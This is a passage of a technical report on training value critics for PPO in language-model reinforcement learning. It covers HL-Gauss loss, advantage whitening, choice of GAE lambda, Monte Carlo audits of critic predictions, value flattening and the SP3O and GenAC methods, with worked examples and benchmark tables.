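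The ablation of the noise weights gives better evidence about what makes EasyPPO stable. Without the weights, performance dropped and then recovered with one critic mini-batch, but collapsed permanently with four. With the weights, both versions kept their gains. The extra critic steps alone therefore don't explain the stability, since they made training worse without the weights. This test covers only the coding task, where returns vary most between prompts. On the maths problems, weighting reduced the link between return noise and gradient size less consistently.

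A higher critic learning rate might also have helped some of the baselines. They took one critic step per batch at twice the policy's learning rate, which is below the range that Li and colleagues recommend.

### Classification in place of squared error

HL-Gauss changes the critic's loss function. *Start Classifying* (2026) applies it to PPO with verifiable rewards. The method divides the range of possible returns into bins, 101 in most of the experiments, and the critic assigns a probability to each. The critic's prediction is the probability-weighted average of the bin centres, so the advantage calculation and the policy update stay the same.

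During training, the code turns each return into a target distribution by centring a narrow bell curve on it and calculating how much of the curve's area falls in each bin. In Zhou and colleagues' coding runs, the bins covered −0.1 to 1.1 and the curve had a standard deviation of 0.009. A return of 1 then puts about 49% of the target in the bin that contains 1 and most of the rest in the two neighbouring bins. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the critic's probabilities, the usual loss for classification.

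*Start Classifying* acknowledges that squared error already has the right minimum for 0/1 rewards, so any benefit must come from easier optimisation. Optimisation may be easier because the gradient for the bin scores is the difference between two probability distributions, so its size is bounded however far the prediction is from the return. The smoothed target may also help by assigning some probability to nearby bins.

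*Start Classifying* reports consistent gains in its own experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average over five maths benchmarks rose from 15.88 with ordinary PPO to 18.74 with HL-Gauss. Classification alone didn't produce this gain, as the average was 15.50 with two bins and 14.86 with 101 bins and no smoothing. Splitting each target between the two nearest bins recovered much of the gain, reaching 17.55. On partial solutions to AIME problems, HL-Gauss also improved the Brier score, a squared-error measure for predicted probabilities, by 19.4%.

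Zhou and colleagues report less favourable results for HL-Gauss. It beat ordinary PPO by 2.85 points on search, close to the 2.22-point gain that *Start Classifying* reports on similar tasks, but scored about one point lower on maths and 2.47 points lower on coding. The base model and reward range differed from those in the original experiments, and *Start Classifying* warns that the best bin range and smoothing width depend on the rewards. Zhou and colleagues also ran HL-Gauss with a single critic mini-batch and without the policy-only exclusion, so their results don't show whether adding it to EasyPPO would improve or weaken performance.

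## How critic errors appear in advantage statistics

The critic's predictions affect the policy only through the advantages. A critic that lags behind the policy shifts the mean advantage, and errors that vary between states widen the spread of the advantages. Many implementations whiten the advantages, which hides both effects, so developers need to log the raw values before whitening.

### From critic error to advantage error

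Let e(s) again be the critic's error in state s. With γ = 1, the TD error at token t equals a perfect critic's TD error plus e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ), where e is zero after the last token. GAE adds up the TD errors with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. The current error e(sₜ) appears once, with a minus sign. Each later error e(sₜ₊ₖ) appears twice, with weights λᵏ⁻¹ and −λᵏ, which leaves (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹. This gives the advantage error stated earlier:

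−e(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [ e(sₜ₊₁) + λe(sₜ₊₂) + λ²e(sₜ₊₃) + … ]

At λ = 1 only −e(sₜ) remains, which acts as a baseline and adds noise but no bias.

When λ is below 1, the critic's errors at later states can bias the gradient. Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B, 100 more tokens follow either choice, and both lead to success half the time. The critic overestimates the value of every later state by 0.2 after A but not after B. For a token followed by n others, the weights on later errors add up to 1 − λⁿ. At λ = 0.95, A's average advantage therefore exceeds B's by 0.2 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 0.2. The difference is 0.13 at λ = 0.99 and zero at λ = 1. When the difference is above zero, the policy learns to prefer A even though B is just as good, and it does so more reliably with a larger batch.

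Wei and colleagues describe this trade-off with two numbers. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between an estimator's average gradient and the true policy gradient. The noise scale ν is the variance of its per-response gradients divided by the squared length of their average. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces ν/B but can't raise the result above c. For example, a biased estimator might have c = 0.6 and ν = 1,000, and an unbiased one c = 1 and ν = 10,000. The biased estimator does better with 100 responses (0.18 against 0.10) but worse with 10,000 (0.57 against 0.71).

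### A critic that lags behind the policy

Suppose the mean reward rises by 0.05 per rollout batch, and each round of critic training closes 10% of the gap between the mean prediction and the mean return. Then

new gap = 0.9 × old gap + 0.05

The gap starts at zero and reaches 0.33 after ten batches and 0.44 after twenty. It settles at 0.5, where the critic's predictions and the reward both rise by 0.05 per batch. At λ = 1, the mean raw advantage is then +0.5. If the critic lags equally in every state, the lag adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the value loss and doesn't change explained variance (EV).

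A reward between 0 and 1 can't rise this fast for more than twenty batches, so a lag of 0.5 is more likely with reward-model scores, which have a wider range. In the main *T1* run, the mean reward rose by about 0.002 per step, so a critic that closed 10% of its gap per step would have lagged by 0.02. The lag should fade once the reward levels off, halving about every seven batches in this example. If the mean advantage stays far from zero for much longer, the critic's offset probably has another cause.

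The mean advantage shows the full lag only at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, a lag of 0.5 raises it by just 0.01 over a 1,000-token response. Developers who use a lower λ for the policy therefore also need to compare the critic's mean prediction with the mean actual return.

Whitening removes a uniform lag by subtracting the batch mean of 0.5, which leaves the same update that a critic without the lag would have produced. It doesn't fully remove a lag that differs between prompts. If half the prompts improve by 0.1 per batch and the rest don't improve, the critic ends up 1.0 too low on the first half and correct on the second. The mean advantage is still 0.5, but subtracting it leaves errors of +0.5 on the first half and −0.5 on the second, with a variance of 0.25.

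### A critic with noisy predictions

At λ = 1, the variance of the raw advantages is the return noise R plus the variance of the critic's error, P_A. If the return noise is 0.09, as for the earlier prompts with success rates of 90% and 10%, and the critic's error variance rises from 0.02 to 0.25, the standard deviation of the advantages rises from √0.11 ≈ 0.33 to √0.34 ≈ 0.58.

Whitening divides the advantages by this standard deviation, so a token that raises the chance of success by 0.1 has an average whitened advantage of 0.30 with the first critic and 0.17 with the second. The useful signal with the second critic is about 57% as large as with the first, and critic errors account for 74% of the variance, compared with 18% for the first.

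The table compares this critic with one that has the original error variance but is 0.5 too low everywhere.

| Critic | Value loss | EV | Mean raw advantage | Standard deviation | Signal after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Same, but 0.5 too low everywhere | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 100% |
| Error variance 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.58 | 57% |

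The last two critics have almost the same value loss, but if the code whitens the advantages, only the noisy one harms the update.

Turning whitening off wouldn't remove the harm from the noisy critic. The signal would keep its size, but the noise would be 1.8 times as large, and the policy would need about three times as many responses for an equally precise gradient with or without whitening. Noisier advantages make the policy's gradients larger when whitening is off, while whitened gradients stay about the same size but contain less signal. In a Sokoban run by Pan and colleagues, gradient norms were high for about the first 150 steps, while EV was low. They attribute this to noisy advantages, although an early policy also differs from a later one in other ways.

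### Whitening when the policy is nearly perfect

Whitening can also magnify small advantages. If the policy solves every prompt half the time and the critic is perfect, successes and failures have whitened advantages of +1 and −1 at the start of a response. At a success rate of 99%, the raw values are 0.01 and −0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.0995, so each failure gets a whitened advantage of about −10. In a batch where every response succeeds, the raw advantages differ only because the critic's predictions differ. If those predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02, whitening multiplies the differences by 50.

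For this reason, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) recommends using raw, unwhitened advantages. Qi, Zhou and Lee trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, with a checker supplying the reward. With whitening, the range of the advantages kept growing as the policy approached a perfect score. Without it, the range stayed small, training reward was about the same, and accuracy on AIME 2025 problems held up better. On a larger set of about 40,300 problems, removing whitening brought only a modest gain. They suggest this is because the policy was still some way from solving the training set.

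Another objection to subtracting the mean is that it can turn a small positive advantage negative. This argument seems weaker, because with an accurate critic the mean is close to zero in a large batch, so few signs change. When the mean is far from zero, the usual cause is an offset in the critic's values, and subtracting the mean corrects the sign. For example, if the critic's values lag 0.5 below the true values, a raw advantage of +0.2 corresponds to a true advantage of −0.3.

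Raw advantages may also reduce the updates near the end of training less than Qi and colleagues expect, because Adam cancels much of any slow decrease in gradient size.

### What to log before whitening

The table assumes λ = 1, rewards of 0 and 1, and no KL penalty.

| Raw advantage statistic | With an accurate critic | Error it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Near 0 | Offset or lag |
| Standard deviation | Near the square root of the return noise | Errors that differ between states |
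| Tails, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles | Between −1 and 1 | Extreme predictions |
| Share positive among successes and among failures | 100% and 0% | Predictions outside the reward range |
| Mean by token position | Near 0 at every position | Errors that depend on progress through the response |
| Mean by response length | Often not 0 | Errors linked to length, after a correction |

The mean advantage is easy to overinterpret because all the tokens in a response share one outcome. For 512 responses to different prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.33, the standard error of the mean is about 0.015 no matter how many tokens the responses contain, so a mean of 0.02 could easily be sampling noise.

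The standard deviation is hard to interpret on its own because return noise changes as the policy improves. If the batch has several responses per prompt, the critic's error variance at the prompt state is the variance of the first-token advantages minus the within-prompt variance of returns. In the noise example, this would be 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25.

The tails and the share of positive advantages both expose impossible predictions. At λ = 1, a failed response can have a positive advantage only if the critic predicted less than 0, and a successful one can have a negative advantage only if it predicted more than 1. A critic with an ordinary linear output can do either. In the small-dataset test by Qi and colleagues, predictions strayed outside this range and training became unstable. They fixed this by passing the critic's output z through a bounded function:

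V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (½ + arctan(z)/π)

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. Training then became stable and the reward approached 1. On the larger dataset, removing the bound slowed the rise in reward and lowered the AIME score. At λ = 1, bounding the critic makes both shares correct automatically, so they no longer measure the critic's accuracy.

At lower λ, a token in a successful response can correctly have a negative advantage, because the token may have made success less likely. It is still useful to compare the share of positive advantages in successful and failed responses. If the two shares are about the same, the outcome has little influence on the update.

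The interpretation of the mean advantage at each token position depends on λ. Suppose the critic's predictions start 4 too low and the error shrinks evenly to zero over 2,000 tokens, which is roughly what can happen when the critic is initialized from a reward model. At λ = 1, the mean advantage is +4 at the first token, +2 halfway through and near 0 at the end, so the curve shows the size of the error. At λ = 0.95, the advantage reflects only how the error changes over about the next 20 tokens. The error shrinks by 0.002 per token, which adds 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 to the advantage almost everywhere. A much flatter curve at λ = 0.95 is therefore not evidence of a better critic.

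Token positions should be counted from the start of the response. The critic's input shows how many tokens the policy has already written, but not how many will follow. Grouping advantages by distance from the end, or by final length, therefore uses information that isn't available to the critic when it predicts the value. For example, half the responses to a prompt might be short and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half long and succeed 10% of the time. The true value after the prompt is 0.5, so even a perfect critic gives the first token an average advantage of +0.4 in short responses and −0.4 in long ones.

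Restricting the comparison to late positions avoids this problem. In the runs of Shen and colleagues, the average return of responses longer than 24,000 tokens rose from −0.90 to 0.24 during training. A critic that still predicted −0.90 would produce a mean advantage of about +1.14 beyond token 24,000 at λ = 1. This would be a real error, because the critic's input at those positions already shows that the response is long.

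Shen and colleagues also plot the mean raw advantage across failed responses of more than 20,000 tokens, separately for easy and hard prompts. The reward for failure is −1. On hard prompts the mean stays near zero throughout the response, so the critic predicted failure. On easy prompts it stays below −1, so the critic predicted success. A prompt-specific baseline should produce this difference. But a critic that used only the prompt could produce the same pattern, so the plot doesn't show whether the critic detected the reasoning going wrong.

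### Separate lambdas for the policy and the critic

The weight of the final reward in a token's advantage halves for every 13.5 tokens between that token and the end of the response at λ = 0.95, and for every 69 tokens at λ = 0.99. The advantage of an early token in a long response therefore depends on how the critic's predictions change over the next few dozen tokens. These changes can assign credit correctly if the critic is accurate, but at early positions, a critic whose targets use λ = 0.95 rarely learns from outcomes.

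Yuan and colleagues therefore used decoupled GAE, with λ = 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy. They argue that noisy targets harm the critic's regression less than noisy advantages harm the policy gradient. In their maths runs with a checker, they again kept the critic's λ at 1 but varied the policy's.

| Policy λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
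| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

The scores for λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.99 are too close to rank, but λ = 1 scored worst on all three benchmarks. This is indirect evidence that the critic's predictions within responses were useful, because at λ = 0.95 they supplied nearly all of the signal for early tokens.

Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used in this calculation without biasing the policy gradient. Their derivation correctly drops the current prediction as a baseline, but the remaining terms still contain predictions for later states. Errors in those predictions bias the gradient, as the example with tokens A and B shows, although using a different λ for the critic does not cause bias by itself.

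Qi and colleagues make this point and give some evidence for it. In their small-dataset test, they first replaced PPO's limit on probability ratios with a limit on the change in each token's probability. Training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at λ = 0.99. Changing λ affected both the advantages and the critic's targets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bias in the advantages. During the unstable training, EV measured against the λ = 0.99 targets rose quickly to nearly 1, which shows how GAE targets can inflate EV. Keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy but using actual returns as the critic's targets made the reward more stable and sped up convergence.

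### Lambda that depends on response length

A fixed λ looks the same number of tokens ahead in every response. Length-adaptive GAE, which Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *VAPO*, makes this distance proportional to the response length H. The GAE weights 1 + λ + λ² + … add up to about 1/(1 − λ), so setting λ to 1 − 1/(αH) makes the sum αH. They use α = 0.05. The sum is then 5% of the response length, and λ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000. (The formula fails at 20 tokens or fewer, where λ would be zero or negative.)

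The paper motivates this method by noting that at λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has almost no weight. But with α = 0.05, the final reward's weight in the advantage of a long response's first token is still only e⁻²⁰, about two billionths. The method mainly extends the range of later predictions that affect each token's advantage, from about 20 tokens to 500 in a 10,000-token response. Other developers have chosen much larger values of α.

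| α | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Average weight over the response | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 5% | *VAPO* |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 10% | Wei and colleagues |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 37% | Qi and colleagues |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 43% | Wei and colleagues |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 73% | Wei and colleagues, Shen and colleagues |

The *VAPO* ablation trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a checker. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 without length-adaptive λ, 33 without separate λ values for the policy and critic, and 5 for plain PPO. The paper removes seven components one at a time, and the drops add up to 123 points, but the full method beats plain PPO by only 55. The components must depend on one another, so length-adaptive λ might not add 15 points to a different recipe. In the later comparison by Zhou and colleagues, VAPO scored below ordinary PPO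 on both maths and coding.

The maths results of Wei and colleagues fit the idea that a small α causes bias that larger batches can't remove. GRPO outperformed PPO with α = 0.1 once batches reached about 1,000 responses, but it only matched PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5.

Values of λ very close to 1 are also worth testing. Qi and colleagues found that a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted their small training set fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 declined after an early peak. λ = 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning, and α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with 0.999888 on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked reasoning tasks. They chose 0.999888 so that 40% of the final signal would reach the first token of an 8,192-token response, which corresponds to an α of about 1.1. Averaged over two seeds, 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards for critics both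 with and without extra information. They note that DeepSeek's R1 work reported comparing only 0.95 and 1 for long responses, and so skipped this range.

The best λ also depends on what counts as a step. Li and colleagues computed one advantage per turn for their shopping agent and found λ = 0.9, with γ = 0.99, relatively stable. With these settings, a final reward ten turns away has a weight of about 0.3 in the advantage. If they had computed one advantage per token, the weight would fall to that level after only ten tokens.

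### The earlier RLHF comparison

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues compared λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 in the same RLHF set-up as their clipping test. Training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argued that a pretrained policy puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient's variance is already low and there is little reason to accept bias to reduce it further.

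Later work supports their warning about very low λ but not a general rule that λ = 1 is best. Yuan and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues both got better results with slightly lower values on tasks with verifiable rewards. The 2024 comparison tested no value between 0.95 and 1. It also came before separate λ values for the advantages and the critic's targets became common in language-model training, so lowering λ probably made both worse. The later tests don't use a reward model trained on human preferences, so they don't contradict the RLHF result, and λ = 1 is still a sensible first choice for short RLHF responses.

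## Checking the critic inside a response with extra sampled continuations

Advantage statistics can show that a critic's predictions are too low, too noisy or wrong at certain lengths, but not whether they drop at the token where a particular response goes wrong, because each response has only one outcome. Checking this requires sampling more continuations from the middle of the response. All the language-model evidence in this section comes from tasks with automatically computed rewards, mostly maths.

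### How a critic can miss a mistake

In the earlier example with success rates of 90% and 10%, a critic that predicted only each prompt's average success rate had a pooled EV of 0.64. Suppose such a critic predicts 0.8 throughout a 1,000-token response because the policy solves that prompt 80% of the time. At token 600 the policy makes a sign error that lowers the true value from 0.8 to 0.1, and the response fails.

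| Critic | Advantage of the mistaken token, λ = 1 | Advantage of the next tokens, λ = 1 | Advantage of the mistaken token, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Knows only the prompt's difficulty | −0.8 | −0.8 | About 0 |

At λ = 1, using the second critic penalises the 400 tokens after the mistake as heavily as the mistake itself. This averages out over many responses, so it only adds noise. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight at the mistake and the critic's prediction stays constant, so the policy learns almost nothing from the mistake. Within-prompt EV would show that this critic's predictions don't depend on the response, but it wouldn't locate the errors.

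### The Monte Carlo audit

A Monte Carlo audit estimates true values at chosen points and compares them with the critic's predictions.

1. Take the policy and critic from the same checkpoint and sample fresh responses to a mix of easy and hard prompts.
2. Cut each response at several points, for example after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its tokens, or at the ends of reasoning steps.
3. Sample K continuations of each prefix from the current policy, with the temperature and total length limit used in training.
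4. Score each continuation with the training reward and average the returns. In RLHF, the return also includes the KL penalties after the cut.
5. Compare this average with the critic's prediction at the same prefix, and compare how both change from one cut to the next.

The length limit in step 3 is easy to get wrong. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* allowed every continuation 8,192 new tokens, although training limited the whole response to 8,192. Continuations of long prefixes therefore had more room than in training, which could make the Monte Carlo values of those prefixes slightly too high.

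With a 0/1 reward, the standard error of a Monte Carlo value from K continuations is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true value. For K = 16 and p = 0.5, it is √(0.25/16) = 0.125. The difference between the values of two prefixes is noisier because both have sampling error. The table shows how much generation is needed to audit 64 responses of 2,000 tokens at the five cuts above, assuming that continuations average 1,000 tokens.

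| K | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error of a difference | Tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.3 million |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 5.1 million |
| 64 | 0.063 | 0.09 | 20.5 million |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.04 | 81.9 million |

A rollout batch of 512 such responses contains about a million tokens, so an audit with K = 16 generates as many tokens as five batches. That is practical at a few checkpoints. The audit would reveal the drop of 0.7 in the example, but reliably detecting a drop of 0.1 around p = 0.5 requires about 200 continuations on each side of the drop.

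An audit that averages over many prefixes needs fewer continuations per prefix, provided it corrects for sampling error. The expected squared gap between a prediction and a Monte Carlo value is the critic's squared error plus p(1 − p)/K, where p is the true probability of success and K is the number of continuations. At K = 16, a perfect critic can appear to have a mean squared error of up to 0.016. If m is the Monte Carlo value, subtracting m(1 − m)/(K − 1) from the squared gap at each prefix removes this excess on average. Prefixes from the same response tend to share errors, so the audit's precision depends more on the number of responses than on the number of prefixes.

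Spending more samples on uncertain prefixes also helps. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* audited 64 responses at 19 points each. It began with 128 continuations per prefix and added 64 at a time, up to a total of 256, until the 95% confidence interval had a half-width of about 0.04 or less. Only prefixes with a success rate below about 5% or above 95% can stop at 128. Even with this adaptive sampling, the audit needs at least 155,000 continuations.

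The same paper divides the critic's squared error into two parts, which is useful for reporting an audit:

critic error = error of the response's mean prediction + error in the changes within the response

For the failed response above, suppose we audit the critic only at 30% and 90%, where the true values are 0.8 and 0.1. A critic that predicts 0.45 at both points has no error in the mean, but its error within the response is 0.35² = 0.1225 because it misses the fall.

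For agents, continuing from a prefix also means restoring the environment, and each step can be slow. Yu, Yang and colleagues (*ProAct*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play games such as 2048 and Sokoban, with rewards from the game. The model needed three to six seconds per move, so sixteen 50-move continuations would take 40 to 80 minutes if run one after another. The researchers instead used a fast random player for the continuations. The resulting averages helped with training, but they estimate how well the random player would do from a position, so they can't serve as the true values in an audit of the language model's critic.

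### Calibration error and AUC

Two cheaper measures use only the critic's predictions and the outcomes that training already provides. Calibration error measures whether predictions match success rates. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |mean prediction in bin − success rate in bin|

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

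For the prompts with success rates of 90% and 10%, measured before the policy has written anything, four critics compare as follows.

| Predictions for easy and hard prompts | EV | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (perfect) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.4 and −0.4 (0.5 too low) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (too close together) | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (constant) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

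Calibration error detects the offset that EV ignores. AUC shows that the third critic ranks prompts perfectly and that only its scale is wrong, which EV alone can't establish. The constant critic shows that calibration error isn't enough by itself. Calibration error and AUC both need a yes-or-no outcome. For reward-model scores, a rank correlation and a plot of mean return against prediction give similar information.

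Pooled AUC has the same weakness as pooled EV, since a critic can score well by predicting which prompts are easy. Comparing successes only with failures on the same prompt, at the same point in the response, removes this advantage. A critic whose predictions depend only on the prompt then scores exactly 0.5.

*Knowing When to Ask* reports both measures for a critic in a tool-using model with exact-match rewards. Warmup on a curated set of responses gave a calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.137 for randomly chosen data and 0.238 without warmup. After the random warmup, AUC was 0.72 and the predictions were too close together. The narrow spread matters because the method computes a segment's advantage as the change in the critic's prediction across it (λ = 0), so predictions with half the correct spread halve every advantage before the final segment. With the full method, AUC was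 0.93 for the 7-billion-parameter model. However, this AUC tests how well the critic recognises difficulty, since it measures how well the critic's first prediction separates questions that the model can answer without tools from those it can't.

The paper also checks the critic within responses, without extra continuations, by looking at events that should clearly raise or lower its prediction. The prediction rose 79.4% of the time after the model extracted information from a tool's output, and fell 72.1% of the time when the model's summary lost an answer that the tool had returned. These rates are well above chance, but they don't show whether the changes were the right size. Developers of other agents could run the same check wherever they can identify clear intermediate successes and failures.

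### An early comparison with learned critics

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known audit in *VinePPO*. They trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems with a 0/1 checker. They took the critics' EV of between 0.7 and 0.9 as a sign of adequate training, then sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses.

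The critic often gave high values to prefixes that were almost certain to fail and low values to promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value started low and reached about 65%. Its errors grew towards the end of the response, even though outcomes are usually easier to predict there. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic had memorised openings similar to its training data and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

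They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and asked which had the highest value. For most of training the critic chose the best one about as often as chance would. One might suspect that the five steps were usually about equally good, since most steps in their data barely changed the chance of success. But averages of a few fresh continuations identified the best step much more reliably, so there were real differences to find. (If all five steps were certain to succeed, sampled averages would tie exactly and a critic's predictions wouldn't, which could exaggerate the gap depending on how ties count.)

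The proposed remedy, VinePPO, drops the critic and estimates values by sampling during training, with nine continuations per reasoning step by default. A step's advantage is the Monte Carlo value estimate after it minus the one before it. The nine-sample value estimates were within 0.05 of the 256-sample values 70–90% of the time. This agreement must come mostly from steps with values near 0 or 1, because the closest estimates to 0.5 that nine samples can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both more than 0.05 away.

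Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one. On the same hardware, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster for the larger model and 3 times faster for the smaller one. Raising the number of continuations from one to three and then nine improved accuracy each time. These results are good evidence that better values within responses can help the policy, but the models and critic recipes are now old, so the results don't show that every later critic has the same fault.

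### Value flattening

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026) found a similar fault in a newer set-up and named it value flattening. Monte Carlo values change sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions stay comparatively flat. The main analysis used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths problems with a 0/1 checker. The critic had 20 batches of warmup and trained on actual returns, so neither a cold start nor a low λ can be the cause.

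The example responses are unrepresentative because they were chosen for their large value changes, but the broader comparison of neighbouring points shows the same problem. The Monte Carlo changes spread over a wide range, while the critic's changes cluster near zero. As PPO training continued, response-level AUC rose, meaning that the critic's mean prediction for a response better separated successes from failures, but the share of prediction variance within responses fell.

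The paper gives two causes. The first comes from splitting the value loss. With γ = λ = 1 and one final reward R, every token in a response has the target R. If vₜ is the prediction at token t of T, and v̄ is the mean prediction, then

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The first term is the squared error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the predictions within the response. The four-token example at the start of the report has predictions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 and a reward of 1, so the mean prediction is 0.575 and the loss is 0.181 + 0.022 = 0.203. The paper describes the second term as an implicit penalty on variation.

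Despite the variance penalty in this identity, an accurate critic can have a lower loss than a flat one. Suppose responses to a prompt succeed half the time, and the outcome becomes certain halfway through. A critic that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. An accurate critic predicts 0.5 and then 1 in a successful response, so its mean is 0.75 and its loss is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. The variance penalty adds 0.0625, but the first term falls by three times as much. With enough data, predicting the true value at every state still minimizes squared error. The penalty can only flatten a critic that hasn't yet learned which states need different predictions.

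The second cause, the similarity of gradients from nearby tokens, makes this harder to learn. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so the critic's hidden states for them are similar. The value head's gradients are proportional to those hidden states, so they are similar too. In the paper's measurements, gradients from nearby tokens pointed in similar directions throughout training, and the similarity decreased with distance. Thousands of nearly identical updates push a whole stretch of predictions up or down together, and correcting one prediction relative to its neighbours depends on the small differences between their gradients.

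A test in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, compared the critic's predictions with the true value of every square. With the training settings fixed, the predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. This fits the claim that predictions flatten more when there are more states, but a larger grid also leaves less training data per square. Grid squares don't share long text prefixes, so the game doesn't test the explanation that similar text causes the flattening.

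### Training the critic at three positions

The proposed remedy, sparse PPO (SP3O), applies the value loss at only three points in each response, after 30%, 60% and 90% of its tokens. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still makes predictions at every token, and the policy update doesn't change.

SP3O reduced the critic's mean squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response. The error was measured after subtracting each response's mean, so these figures concern changes within responses. They also come from the same positions where SP3O trains the critic. Each critic was compared with Monte Carlo values from its own policy. The policies had diverged, so part of the difference may come from one policy being easier to predict.

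The policies improved as well. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and six benchmarks of other reasoning.

| Model and benchmarks | PPO | GRPO | SP3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, maths | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| 4 billion parameters, other reasoning | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| 8 billion parameters, maths | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| 8 billion parameters, other reasoning | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

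The gain over PPO is about eight points on maths for the smaller model but only two for the larger one. Using three, four or eight points gave similar results, while using 16 or 64 did little better than ordinary PPO.

The ablation of where to place the points is harder to reconcile with the explanation that fewer and less similar updates help. Three random positions scored 36.59 on maths, below ordinary PPO, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% scored 44.65. Random positions also apply the variance penalty to only three predictions, usually hundreds of tokens apart in a long response, so they should have helped too if that explanation were complete. Regular coverage of the later part of the response may matter more. Adding the 95% point for long responses raised the score from 44.10 to 45.57 and cut repetition from 18.33% to 1.12%.

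### Critics that reason before giving a value

*Bringing Value Models Back* uses a generative critic, GenAC, because an ordinary critic has a fixed number of layers to compute a prefix's value, and complexity theory suggests that some value functions need more sequential steps. GenAC writes a short analysis and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the code divides by ten. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. GenAC makes one prediction per segment of about 120 tokens, and its reward is one minus the squared error of that prediction.

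The paper tested this critic on 14,190 prefixes of maths responses, with 16 continuations each. Its mean squared error was 0.0531, 20% lower than an ordinary critic's 0.0666. Sampling error can account for up to 0.016 of each figure, so the reduction in the critic's own error could be as large as 26%. On problems from other sources, the reduction was 39% to 53%. The errors of ordinary critics varied widely between random seeds but were similar across sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, whereas GenAC's error fell steadily with size.

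A ranking test is closer to what the policy needs. The critics had to pick the best of several candidate segments, and 32 continuations sampled from each segment were used to judge which was best.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Even a perfect critic would score below 100%, because the best candidate is estimated from 32 samples and that estimate is sometimes wrong. GenAC is clearly better here, but it still misses the best of eight candidates two-thirds of the time.

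These results are stronger evidence for reasoning critics than for the theory behind them. Larger ordinary critics may have failed to improve because they are limited in what they can express, or in what they can learn from one noisy outcome per response. The SP3O results favour the second explanation, since changing only where the loss applied made an ordinary critic more accurate.

The benefit to the policy was modest. In a single run, GenAC averaged 51.90 across six maths benchmarks. Three runs of PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic averaged 50.85, and the best reached 51.23. The paper estimates that GenAC uses 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO, and that VinePPO uses 4.3 times as much, assuming four continuations per segment. With VinePPO's usual nine continuations, the same formula gives about nine times PPO's computation. Using fewer, longer segments would reduce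 GenAC's computation but make its value estimates coarser.

### Small critics that disagree

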